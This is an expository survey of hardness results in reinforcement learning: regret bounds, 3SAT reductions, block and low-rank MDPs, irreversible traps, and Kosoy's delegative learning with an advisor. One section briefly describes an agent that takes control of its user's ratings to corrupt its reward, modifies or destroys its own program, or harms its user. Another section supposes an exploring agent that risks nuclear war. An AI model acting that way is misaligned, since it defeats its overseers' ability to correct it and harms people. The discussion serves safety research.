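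Spanning capacity describes the worst environment for a policy class. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) show in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with a simulator can fail to do better even in an easier environment. Their environments have a few hidden states, each of which can appear as any of a huge number of images. The agent stays in a good hidden state until its first wrong action, which moves it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. It almost never sees the same image twice, so it can't tell when it has made an error.

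The simulator doesn't help because the bad states have about 2^*H* times as many images as the good ones. For *H* = 20, about one in a million images shows a good state. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a deterministic learner that must return a policy from the class needs exponentially many samples, even though some distribution of starting states would cover everything the policies can reach.

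A learner that can start from such a distribution may still fail for a different reason. In another construction, the starting states include "distractors", which the agent would never reach in a normal episode and where the final reward is reversed. The table gives the average reward for each kind of starting state.

| Starting state | Probability | All actions correct | Only the last action wrong | An earlier action wrong |
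|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Distractor | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every fixed sequence of actions earns 1/2 on average, so the rewards contain no information about which sequence is correct.

The learner can solve this problem if it can also return to any state it has already seen. It picks an image from the last step and returns to it many times, trying the same action each time. If the reward is always 1 or always 0, the state is good or a distractor. If the reward varies like a coin toss, the state is bad. Once the learner knows the states at the last step, it can identify those at the step before, and so on back to the start.

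Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that builds a "policy emulator", a small model that predicts the reward of every policy in the class to within ε. The algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in *H*, log|Π|, 1/ε and the numbers of actions and hidden states. That number also depends on how well the starting distribution covers the states that can follow any action. The result requires that no two hidden states produce the same image. It remains open whether a good starting distribution alone is enough when the class contains the optimal policy, but two standard algorithms fail in that case.

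A designer who trains an agent in a simulator can often save a state and return to it. An agent that learns after deployment usually can't, so the results for ordinary episodes apply to it.

### Counting the password as chance

Kosoy proposes changing what regret measures instead of giving the learner more access. A designer can describe the password game with 2ⁿ hypotheses, one for each password, or with a single hypothesis in which the environment picks a password at random. The best learner behaves the same way and earns the same reward under both descriptions. But its Bayesian regret is large under the first, which compares it with agents that know the password, and zero under the second.

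Kosoy concludes that a good regret bound has to separate what an agent can learn from what it can only discover by luck or exhaustive search. The proposal, an epistemic regret bound, uses a concept from algorithmic statistics called sophistication. Let *K* be the length of the environment's shortest description. One can split a description into a program, which contains the structure, and a string of data for the program to use. The sophistication *P* is the length of the shortest such program, provided that the total length is at most *K* + *c* for some small allowance *c*. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound of about

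$$P^{\alpha}\, 2^{\eta(K+c-P)}\, \tau^{\beta}\, T^{\delta}$$

where τ is now the number of steps the agent may need to get from one state to another, and α, β, η and δ are constants with δ below 1. The bound is polynomial in the structured part of the description and exponential only in the random part.

Suppose an environment has 1,000 bits of structured rules and a 40-bit password. If η is 1 and we ignore *c*, the exponential factor is 2^40, or about 10^12. A bound exponential in the whole description would have a factor of about 10^313. Even the smaller factor allows the learner to fail for a very long time, but no learner could avoid that. Kosoy has not proved such a bound, and designers often couldn't calculate its value because no program can compute *K* or *P* in general.

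Kosoy later suggested that the same idea might work for limits on computing time. To an efficient learner, the key of a pseudorandom sequence is like a password, because no structure helps the learner find it. Kosoy conjectured that an efficient learner might achieve an epistemic regret bound against a time-limited version of Solomonoff's weighting. Pseudorandom sequences are hard to predict, but this wouldn't rule out such a bound, since a 128-bit key would add a factor of 2^(128η) to it.

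The conjecture relies on the idea that pseudorandomness is the only obstacle to efficient learning with this weighting. In support, Kosoy cites a proof that if one-way functions do not exist, then in typical cases an efficient algorithm can compute the length of a string's shortest time-limited description. Kosoy acknowledges that the restriction to typical cases greatly weakens this evidence.

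## Checking whether efficient reinforcement learning is possible

A prediction problem is a decision problem in which actions don't affect the future, so hardness results for prediction also apply to reinforcement learning. If pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient reinforcement learner can compete with all short, fast programs. Researchers therefore look for assumptions about the environment that make efficient learning possible. Some assumptions greatly reduce the data a learner needs but leave the computation as hard as before.

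### Values and features

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action. An episode lasts at most *H* steps. The value *V*^π(*s*) is the expected total reward from state *s* to the end of the episode under policy π, and *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) is the expected total if the agent first takes action *a* and then follows π. The highest achievable values satisfy

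$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + V^*(s')\right]$$

where *s*′ is the next state. With few states, a program can fill in a table of these values, starting from the last step. An agent that knows *Q*\* only has to choose the action with the highest entry.

Most interesting problems have too many states to list in a table. A common solution is to describe each state by *d* numbers, called features, and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them. For example, a simple chess program values a position by counting the pieces of each kind, multiplying each count by a weight, and adding the results. The learner then has to find only *d* weights, however many states there are.

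### From a logical formula to a decision process

If *V*\* and *Q*\* are both weighted sums of known features and there are only a few actions, a learner can find a good policy with a number of samples polynomial in *d* and *H*. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that no polynomial-time learner can find one unless NP = RP, the counterpart of P = NP for randomized programs.

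The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a decision process. Consider these four conditions on three variables:

1. *x* or *y* or *z* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *z* is false.

The only solution is to make *x* and *y* true and *z* false. In the decision process, each state is an assignment of true (T) or false (F) to the variables, together with the number of steps so far. The agent starts with all variables false. In each step, it sees the first condition that its assignment violates and must flip one of the variables in it. It can reach only five assignments:

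| *x*, *y*, *z* | Variables with the wrong value | First violated condition | Possible flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, F, F | *x*, *y* | 1 | *x*, *y* or *z* |
| T, F, F | *y* | 3 | *x* or *y* |
| F, T, F | *x* | 2 | *x* or *y* |
| F, F, T | *x*, *y*, *z* | 4 | *z* |
| T, T, F | None | None | None (the episode ends) |

A violated condition contains at least one variable with the wrong value, because the solution satisfies every condition. An agent that knows the solution can therefore correct one variable at every step.

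The agent earns nothing until it finds the solution or runs out of steps. It then gets a reward of 1 with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{l + D}{H + v}\right)^r$$

where *l* is the number of flips so far, *D* is the number of variables that are still wrong, *v* is the number of variables and *r* is a whole number that sets the difficulty. Let *r* = 2 and *H* = *v*^*r* = 9. An agent that plays perfectly finishes after *l* + *D* flips in total, so the same expression gives the optimal value of every state. At the start, it is (10/12)² ≈ 0.69. Flipping *x* or *y* leaves it unchanged, and flipping *z* reduces it to 0.44. An agent that runs out of steps gets the reward with a probability of at most (2/12)² ≈ 0.03.

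These values are weighted sums of a few features. Write 1 for true and −1 for false, and let *w*ᵢ be the current value of variable *i* and *w*ᵢ\* its value in the solution. *D* is then half of 3 − Σ*w*ᵢ*w*ᵢ\*, and multiplying out the square gives

$$V^* = \frac{1}{144}\left[(10.5 - l)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4} + (10.5 - l)\sum_i w_i w_i^* + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, w_i^* w_j^*\right]$$

This is a sum of seven terms. The learner can compute everything in them except the weights *w*ᵢ\* and *w*ᵢ\**w*ⱼ\*, which encode the solution. In general, 2*v*^*r* features are enough.

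A learner that comes within 1/4 of the optimal value has to find the solution, because the reward for running out of steps is too rare to add much value. It is also too rare to help the search. With 100 variables and *r* = 4, its probability is at most 10^-24, so a learner that plays a trillion episodes will almost certainly never receive it. A program that doesn't know the solution can therefore simulate the process by giving no reward at the last step. If an efficient learner existed, running it on this simulation would solve the formula.

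The construction requires a formula with at most one solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1985 that a randomized polynomial-time method for solving such formulas would imply NP = RP, so in this sense they are no easier to solve than formulas in general.

The same argument rules out low regret. If an efficient learner's average regret were small after polynomially many episodes, the policy from a randomly chosen episode would probably be close to optimal. The competitor here is a very simple program that stores the solution and flips any offered variable whose value differs from the solution. For 100 variables, it stores only 100 bits.

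The proof depends on random rewards. If the process gave a reward of exactly 1/36 whenever the agent ran out of steps with one wrong variable, the agent could tell from each failed episode how many variables were wrong. More generally, exact rewards give the learner linear equations for the weights. With deterministic transitions and rewards, a known algorithm finds an optimal policy in time proportional to *dH*.

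### Exponential bounds and partly linear values

The proof assuming NP ≠ RP rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but the best known algorithms take exponential time. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) tried to close this gap in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In the earlier construction, a learner that plays long enough starts to receive rewards for failed episodes, and those rewards contain information about the solution. Making them exponentially rare would prevent this, but a simple exponential formula for the reward would require too many features.

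The 2023 construction divides each episode into rounds, and in each round the agent goes through the variables and decides which to flip. The probability of a reward is a product with one factor per round, and each factor is a polynomial that decreases as the number of flips in that round increases. An agent that knows the solution corrects all its errors in a single round, so its value depends on the solution through only one polynomial, which keeps the number of features manageable.

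The rules also force the learner to flip variables in violated conditions. Each formula either has a solution or has at least a fixed share of its conditions violated under every assignment. Unless the learner satisfies nearly all the conditions, which would already show that the formula has a solution, it must make many flips in each round. After many rounds, the chance of a reward is exponentially small.

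The resulting lower bound on running time is exponential in about the fourth root of *d* or *H*, whichever is smaller. The best known algorithms take time exponential in *d* or √*H*. But the lower bound assumes the randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the algorithms of October 2026 also refute, so the theorem no longer gives a lower bound. The reduction is still valid, and under a randomized form of the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis it should give a similar bound with an exponent slightly below 1/4. The result based on NP ≠ RP is unaffected.

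These constructions guarantee linear values only for the optimal policy. If every policy has linear values, efficient learning is possible with a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, studied the cases in between. They assume linear values for every policy in a class Π and require the learner to come within ε of the best policy in Π, a goal similar to a regret bound against Π.

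Karimi and Tan prove that this is NP-hard for ε up to 0.05 when Π contains greedy policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of features and choose the action with the highest score. The learner has a simulator here too, so the difficulty doesn't come from limited access to the environment. They also prove an exponential bound for softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to *e* to the power of its score. That proof relies on the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it has the same problem as the 2023 result.

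### When exploration is harder than prediction

Environments in which a few hidden states appear as a huge number of images are examples of block Markov decision processes. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so a decoding function maps each observation to its hidden state. The learner knows a class Φ that contains this function but has to find out which member it is. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, the episode length and log |Φ|.

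The computing time can be much larger than the number of samples needed. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) describes block processes in which finding a near-optimal policy is at least as hard as learning parities from labels that are wrong a third of the time. Polynomially many samples are enough to find such a policy, but no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time.

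That example is hard because it requires difficult prediction, which neural networks often handle well in practice. Golowich and colleagues therefore ask whether exploration can be hard even when prediction is easier. The matching prediction problem is regression, in which the learner gets observations labeled 0 or 1 and has to estimate the probability of a 1 for new observations. This probability depends only on the hidden state.

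Their simplest example has two hidden states, 0 and 1, and episodes of two steps. The starting state is random, and the agent's action, 0 or 1, is added to it modulo 2 to give the second state. An observation of state *b* contains three parts:

- a random string *u*
- a bit that equals *b* plus a secret parity of *u* (modulo 2), except that noise flips it with probability 1/2 − δ
- an encrypted copy of *b*, which ensures that the observation determines the state.

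The goal of exploration is to find policies that reach each state as reliably as possible. To reach state 0 every time, the agent has to choose an action equal to the hidden bit, so it has to learn to read that bit.

In regression, a learner can cancel the hidden bit *b* by adding the label to the noisy bit, which leaves a noisy example of the secret parity. If the label equals *b* 75% of the time and δ = 0.01, that example is wrong 49.5% of the time. An exploring agent has no labels, but it can cancel *b* by adding the noisy bits from the two steps of an episode and subtracting its own action. This combines two sources of heavy noise, so the resulting example is wrong with probability 1/2 − 2δ², or 49.98% for the same δ.

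Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to learn noisy parities grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ as δ shrinks. For a suitable δ, exploration is then harder than regression. In the two-step example, however, an agent that acts at random already reaches each state half the time, which is good enough for many purposes. The full proof uses longer episodes in which random actions rarely reach some states. For any constant *C*, it gives a family of block processes in which exploration takes longer than regression by a factor of at least

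$$(H A S \log|\Phi|)^C$$

where *S* is the number of hidden states and *A* the number of actions.

Another theorem concerns a learner that must earn rewards with the help of a regression oracle. Golowich and colleagues construct block processes in which every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states. The learner can't create informative labels by comparing different actions, so it has no useful queries for the oracle. If there are pseudorandom permutations (reversible pseudorandom functions) that take nearly exponential time to break, the learner needs either exponential time or an oracle with exponentially small error.

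Regression is enough in some special cases, such as when the learner already has data covering everything the policies could reach, or when episodes last only one step, so that random actions explore well. Deterministic transitions between hidden states also help, because fixed action sequences can then reach every state, and the regression oracle can identify sequences that lead to the same state.

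### Changing transitions

Efficient learning is also difficult if the environment's rules change over time. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) studies a setting where an adversary chooses new transition probabilities and losses in every round, without reacting to the learner. The learner sees them after it acts and aims for low policy regret.

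They assume that the environment quickly forgets the past. If two copies of it start in different states and follow the same policy, the difference between their state distributions shrinks by a factor of at least *e*^(−1/τ) per round. The learner runs a version of Hedge that seldom switches policies, which gives the environment time to forget the previous policy. Its expected regret is at most

$$(4 + 2\tau^2)\sqrt{T \log|\Pi|} + \log|\Pi|$$

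With 1,000 policies, a million rounds and τ = 2, the bound is about 31,500, or 3.2% of the rounds, and the learner switches policies at most about 2,600 times on average. The method calculates the expected loss of every policy, so it is efficient only if the class is small.

This early version left open whether an efficient learner exists in general. The later version, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, shows that such a learner would solve learning parity with noise. In a simple reduction that illustrates the idea, the agent goes through the bits of one labeled example per episode and decides which to include. Its state records the parity of the included bits, so the transitions depend on the example and change each episode. At the end, the agent loses 1 if its state differs from the label. A policy that always includes the same bits is a parity rule, so an efficient learner with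 low regret would predict noisy parities well. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) extends this kind of result to agents that must work together.

The parity argument uses episodes about as long as the number of bits, but learning can be hard with short episodes too. Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, proves that achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard even when episodes last three steps, if both rewards and transitions can change arbitrarily. This matters for games with many players, because each player's environment changes whenever the others learn. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that finding the best response to an arbitrary opponent policy can be as hard as learning parity with noise, even if that policy is fixed.

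If the learner sees only the transitions and losses it experiences, more computing time doesn't help, because its regret can be exponential in *H* anyway. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, show that the problem is much milder if only a few steps per episode have changing transitions. An example is a communication network with one vulnerable router. If Λ consecutive steps can change and the learner knows which ones, its regret over *K* episodes is about

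$$H\sqrt{K\,(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Their learner keeps separate records for each possible outcome of the changing steps. Given that outcome, the chance that a policy reaches a later state is the same in every episode, so the learner can still combine data from different episodes.

With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, this bound is 2% of the maximum total loss if one step changes, 9% if two change and 40% if three change. The learner doesn't need to know which steps change, but without that knowledge its regret grows with *K*^(2/3) instead of √*K*. These bounds hold even against policies that use the whole history of an episode. When transitions change, such policies can do better than policies that use only the current state.

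### Tables and linear transitions

Efficient learners exist for decision processes with few states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) states that about *SAH*³/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer in the worst case. With *S* = 100 states, *A* = 4 actions, *H* = 10 steps per episode and rewards of up to 1 per step, getting within 1 of the best total reward takes about 400,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The usual algorithms need about *HSA* = 4,000 computing steps per episode, or 1.6 billion in total, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds.

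Linear decision processes can have any number of states, but their rewards and transition probabilities must be linear in *d* known features. The expected value after an action is then a weighted sum of that action's features, whatever values the learner assigns to the next states. This lets the learner work backward from the last step with ordinary linear regression. The 3SAT construction is not a linear decision process, because only its optimal values are linear.

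Learning a linear process takes about *d*³*H*⁴/ε² episodes, where *d* is the number of features and *H* is the number of steps per episode. With 10 features and 10 steps, this is fewer episodes than learning a tabular process takes once the table has more than 10,000 combinations of state and action.

### Necessary and sufficient oracles

Golowich and colleagues' results leave open which oracle would be enough for block processes. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) show that an oracle they call two-context regression is necessary and sufficient for exploration, under a mild technical condition on Φ. Each example contains two observations and a label whose probability depends on the hidden states behind both observations, and the oracle learns to predict this probability for new pairs.

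Their algorithm learns to reach the hidden states one step at a time:

1. It collects pairs of consecutive observations and mixes them with false pairs, whose second observation comes from a different episode.
2. It uses the oracle to estimate how likely a pair is to be real.
3. It groups second observations that get similar estimates, because they probably come from hidden states that the agent reaches in the same way.
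4. It trains a policy to reach each group and uses these policies to explore the next step.

Rohatgi and Foster prove that the oracle is necessary by turning a regression problem into a two-step decision process. The agent sees the first observation of an example and chooses a number *a* between 0 and 1 as its guess of the label *y*. It then sees the second observation with probability 1 − (*a* − *y*)² and a failure signal otherwise. If the label is 1 and the guess is 0.8, it sees the failure signal 4% of the time. A policy that reaches a particular hidden state as often as possible must guess well for examples that end in that state. An exploration algorithm finds such a policy for every hidden state, and another round of learning shows which policy to use for each second observation.

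If the learner can reset to earlier observations, ordinary regression on single observations is enough. The learner returns to a stored observation many times, tries an action and records what follows. It can then train a model to predict, from the next observation alone, which stored observation and action produced it. Together with Golowich and colleagues' results, this is strong evidence that resets reduce computing time as well as the amount of data needed.

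### Oracles for low-rank processes

In a low-rank decision process, the transition probabilities are still products of feature vectors,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s') \rangle$$

but the learner doesn't know the features. Block processes are a special case. Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the natural counterpart of single-observation regression is not enough for low-rank processes, even with resets.

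*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless gives a learner that uses only supervised learning. The two results are compatible because the oracles differ. Rohatgi and Foster's oracle only has to work on data that fit its assumptions exactly, while Huang and colleagues' oracle must find nearly the best member of a class for any data distribution, which can be much harder.

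Earlier methods for low-rank processes also needed a planning oracle, which finds the best policy in a learned model. Huang and colleagues replace planning with evaluation, which only estimates how well a given policy does. Their actor-critic algorithm has an actor, which is the current policy, and a critic, which estimates the values of the actor's actions. The learner fits a model to its data and adds a bonus to the reward for actions it has little data about. The critic then evaluates the policy in this model and the actor shifts toward actions with higher estimates, working from the last step back to the first.

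In the best known reductions to supervised learning, evaluation works with much larger learning errors than planning does. With 4 actions, 10 steps and a required accuracy of 0.1, evaluation allows a supervised learning error of about 10^-4, while planning requires one below 10^-14 (ignoring constants). A better way to plan may exist, since these figures only describe known methods. A practical version of the algorithm beat existing methods on most of the standard simulated control tasks used in experiments.

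### Using the oracles less often

Even with a good oracle, calling it after every episode takes a lot of computation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization and Offline Estimation* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reduces the number of calls to about *H* log log *T* over *T* episodes, if the learner knows *T* in advance. The learner draws its policies from a fixed mixture for a long stretch of episodes, so the episodes in that stretch are independent and an ordinary estimation method can fit a model to them. A planning oracle then chooses the mixture for the next stretch.

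With 10 steps and a million episodes, *H* log log *T* is about 43 planning calls. The previous best method for processes with few states needed *S*²*A* times as many, or about 1.7 million for 100 states and 4 actions. For linear processes, the new method's regret is about *T*^(3/4) instead of √*T*. If rewards are at most 1 per episode, the regret over a million episodes is 3.2% of the maximum total reward instead of 0.1%, again ignoring other factors.

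| Assumption about the environment | Oracle | Guarantee, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Few states | None | Within ε of the best policy after *SAH*³/ε² episodes |
| Linear transitions and rewards, known features | None | Within ε after *d*³*H*⁴/ε² episodes |
| Block process | Regression on pairs of observations | Efficient exploration if the oracle is efficient |
| Block process with resets | Regression on single observations | Efficient exploration if the oracle is efficient |
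| Low-rank process, finite model class Θ | Supervised learning for any data distribution | Within ε after *H*⁵*d*³*A*² log\|Θ\|/ε² episodes |
| Few states, known model class | Estimation and planning, *H* log log *T* calls each | Regret of order √*T* |
| Linear process, known model class | Estimation and planning, *H* log log *T* calls each | Regret of order *T*^(3/4) |

All of these guarantees are for the realizable case. Karimi and Tan show that agnostic learning can be NP-hard even if the values of every policy in the class are linear.

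## Handling irreversible mistakes

Most of the learners described so far can recover from a failure or start a new episode after it. An agent that acts only once in the real world may be unable to do either. A trap is an action that causes a large, irreversible loss of long-term value. When traps are possible, low regret can be impossible to achieve even with only two candidate environments.

### Two mirrored environments

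Kosoy's standard example has two actions and two absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. One state, heaven, gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other, hell, gives −1. In environment X, action A leads to heaven and action B leads to hell. In environment Y, the two actions are swapped.

The learner knows nothing about its environment before its first action, so it chooses A with the same probability *p* in both. A wrong choice costs 2 per round for *T* rounds. The expected regrets are therefore

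$$\text{Regret}_X = 2(1-p)T, \qquad \text{Regret}_Y = 2pT$$

The learner's regrets in the two environments add up to 2*T*, so at least one is *T* or more, and no learner has sublinear regret in both. More computing time or more rounds wouldn't help, because the learner finds out which environment it is in only after making a choice it can't undo.

Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment resets. Others, like Poland and Hutter's, score competitors on the history that the learner produced, so the agent has no further regret once it is trapped. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that learners with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*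 (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a similar theorem that, in general environments, an agent certain to become optimal in the long run must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

As in the password game, regret depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. If a fair coin inside a single environment decides which action leads to heaven, every learner has zero regret, even though it ends up in hell half the time.

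### Attacks, corrupted rewards and self-modification

Kosoy uses traps to represent several dangers that people associate with advanced AI. If an agent's action destroys the agent or changes its program, the original agent never acts again. One can model this as a move to an absorbing state whose reward is the expected value of the world as it continues without the agent. An attack on the user can be modeled the same way if the harm is permanent.

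Corrupting the reward is a less obvious irreversible mistake. Suppose a user rates an agent's work, and the agent finds a way to control the ratings. The recorded reward rises but no longer measures what the user wants. The agent is now in a state that has low value by the user's real preferences, and the ratings can no longer correct it. The agent can't learn to avoid such states by trial and error, because it can't recover from the first one it enters.

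Kosoy calls an action a trap if it lowers the best long-term average reward the agent can expect as the planning horizon grows without limit. An outcome that no policy can avoid, such as the heat death of the universe, doesn't make any action a trap. Over a finite horizon, whether an action is a trap is a matter of degree. A mistake that wipes out 1,000 rounds of reward ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but loses only 0.1% of the reward in a run of a million.

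### Whether to give up regret

In 2018, Jessica Taylor argued in a discussion with Kosoy that traps are a reason to abandon regret as the standard for intelligent agents. The alternative is Bayes-optimality, where the agent starts with a fixed prior and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. This standard is well defined even in the mirrored example. If the prior gives environment X a probability of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent chooses A and expects a reward of 0.8 per round. The agent may still end up in hell, but its designer can explain why it took the risk.

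Taylor thought that guarantees of eventual optimality suited limited optimization problems, but not decisions that steer a civilization. People have avoided nuclear war by thinking about it, without starting wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that "learning" in this theory means only that the agent doesn't know its environment at first. A learner can use what it already knows to reject an action without trying it.

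Taylor then described a learner that assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial. Posterior sampling, a standard method, draws one hypothesis at random according to the learner's beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. A learner using this method would have a 5% chance of starting a war in each learning period. Kosoy outlined a solution but did not develop it in full, suggesting that a better learner would first discard the dangerous hypothesis, since the learner's initial peaceful policy would lose value quickly if that hypothesis were true.

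Kosoy objected to relying on Bayes-optimality because an agent can be optimal for its prior and still do very badly in the actual world. If its prior makes it plausible that raising its left arm leads to hell, it will never raise the arm and so never discover its error. Kosoy wanted a theory that explains why intelligent agents succeed in the world they live in. Taylor answered that evolution could have selected a prior that worked from many simple ones, but agreed that the existence of such a prior needs an explanation.

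Kosoy speculated that humanity has survived partly because a small group can seldom do irreversible damage to everyone, so each human life resembles an episode from which later generations can learn. Taylor doubted that this assumption was safe, because foreseeable technology could kill most people. The mirrored example partly supports Taylor because it shows that no method of learning can replace prior knowledge if the first mistake is final, but it doesn't show where a good prior would come from.

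### Computing a Bayes-optimal policy

Traps also make Bayes-optimality hard to compute. Given an explicit list of small environments without traps, posterior sampling comes close to Bayes-optimality over long horizons and runs in time polynomial in the size of the list, so Bayes-optimality is weakly feasible. If the environments can have traps, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even if every environment is deterministic.

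A 3SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions, each involving three different variables, shows why. Each condition has its own environment, where the learner sets the variables to true or false one at a time. The learner goes to heaven as soon as it satisfies the condition, and to hell if it sets all the variables without satisfying it. Each environment has only 102 states, one for each variable plus heaven and hell.

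If all 400 environments are equally likely, the learner's chance of reaching heaven is the share of the conditions that its choices satisfy. It can't improve on a fixed list of choices by reacting to what it sees, because all it sees before the end is that it isn't in heaven yet. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore the assignment that satisfies the most conditions. If some assignment satisfies every condition, then so does any policy whose chance of reaching heaven is less than 1/400 below the best possible, and finding such an assignment is NP-hard. In general, with *N* environments, getting closer to the optimum than about 1/*N* is NP-hard.

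Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that even if some assignment satisfies every condition, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies more than 7/8 of them by any fixed margin. Choosing at random already satisfies 7/8 on average, which is 350 of the 400 conditions in this example.

### Approximation ratios and the Unique Games Conjecture

In 2023, Kosoy proposed looking for the best approximation that an efficient algorithm can guarantee. One of her measures starts from a baseline policy π₀ and asks what fraction of the possible improvement a policy π achieves:

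$$\frac{V(\pi) - V(\pi_0)}{V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_0)}$$

Here *V* is the expected reward under the prior and π\* is the Bayes-optimal policy. If the baseline earns 0.875, the best policy earns 1 and the learner earns 0.9, the ratio is 0.2.

The 3SAT example limits how strong such a theorem can be. A polynomial-time algorithm can always find a baseline that satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. If another polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed even 1% of the remaining improvement, it would beat 7/8 by a fixed margin on formulas that can be fully satisfied, which Håstad's theorem rules out unless P = NP. A positive result must therefore guarantee a fraction of the improvement that shrinks as the problem grows, or restrict the environments or the baseline.

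Kosoy mentioned the Unique Games Conjecture as a possible source of such ratios. In a unique game, each condition links two variables, and the value of either determines the value the other must have. The conjecture is that, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the conditions can hold together from games in which almost none can. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*.

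The proof settles the best ratio for some simple planning problems. If each condition in the example involves two variables instead of three, the best known efficient algorithm guarantees about 94.0% of the optimal value. Håstad had shown that guaranteeing more than 21/22, or about 95.5%, is NP-hard. Earlier work had derived a limit of 94.0% from the conjecture, so the proof closes the gap between the algorithm's guarantee and the known limit. More generally, Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that, if the conjecture is true, a standard method called semidefinite programming gives the best possible ratio for every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many conditions of a fixed type as possible.

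General Bayesian planning doesn't have this form. The learner can react to what it observes, so a policy may need a separate choice for each of exponentially many histories. The proof gives neither an algorithm nor a best ratio for that problem. It also doesn't affect the example with three variables per condition, because Håstad's theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Kosoy has also suggested looking for priors that allow safe exploration. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true, and the agent takes only actions that are on the lists of all its remaining hypotheses. Its observations may rule out some hypotheses, which can make more actions certain to be safe. Checking in general whether a prior allows low regret is NP-hard, but checking whether this procedure succeeds is weakly feasible. Kosoy speculated that finding the most probable set of hypotheses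 for which it works might be related to the Unique Games Conjecture. That connection hasn't been established, so the proof of the conjecture doesn't settle the question.

### Asking an advisor

Delegation gives the learner knowledge about traps that it couldn't safely acquire on its own. In each round of Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner either acts or lets an advisor act in its place. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and what happens next.

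The theory assumes an advisor that never enters a trap and, in every state, takes an optimal action with a probability greater than ε. The learner has a finite list of *N* hypotheses. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts a policy that is optimal if that hypothesis is true.
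2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis says that the advisor sometimes takes this action in the current state. If so, it acts.
3. If some remaining hypothesis says that the advisor would never take the action, it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the learner discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes only actions it knows to be safe, and delegates when it knows of none.

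In the mirrored example, suppose the learner draws hypothesis X and wants to choose A. Under hypothesis Y, the advisor would never choose A, so the learner delegates. If the advisor chooses A, the learner rules out hypothesis Y, and a single request has solved a problem that it could not solve through any amount of independent learning.

The learner avoids traps as long as the true hypothesis stays on its list, because it then takes only actions that the advisor might take. The probability that it discards the true hypothesis is at most about η*N*.

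The bound on requests comes from counting information. When the learner delegates because of a doubtful action, hypotheses with a total probability of at least η say that the advisor takes this action more than a fraction ε of the time, and others with a total probability of at least η say that it never does. The advisor's choice therefore provides information of order ηε on average. Identifying one of *N* equally likely hypotheses takes ln *N* units of information, so the expected number of requests is at most of order

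$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

With 10 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this is about 23,000, and the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most about 1%. A lower threshold makes the learner safer but increases the number of requests.

Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, which gives a planning horizon of *h* = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. With the best settings, total regret is of order *h*^(3/4), and the learner makes on the order of *h*^(1/4) requests to its advisor. Unlike an imitator, the learner can do much better than its advisor. If all actions are safe, even an advisor that acts at random meets the assumptions.

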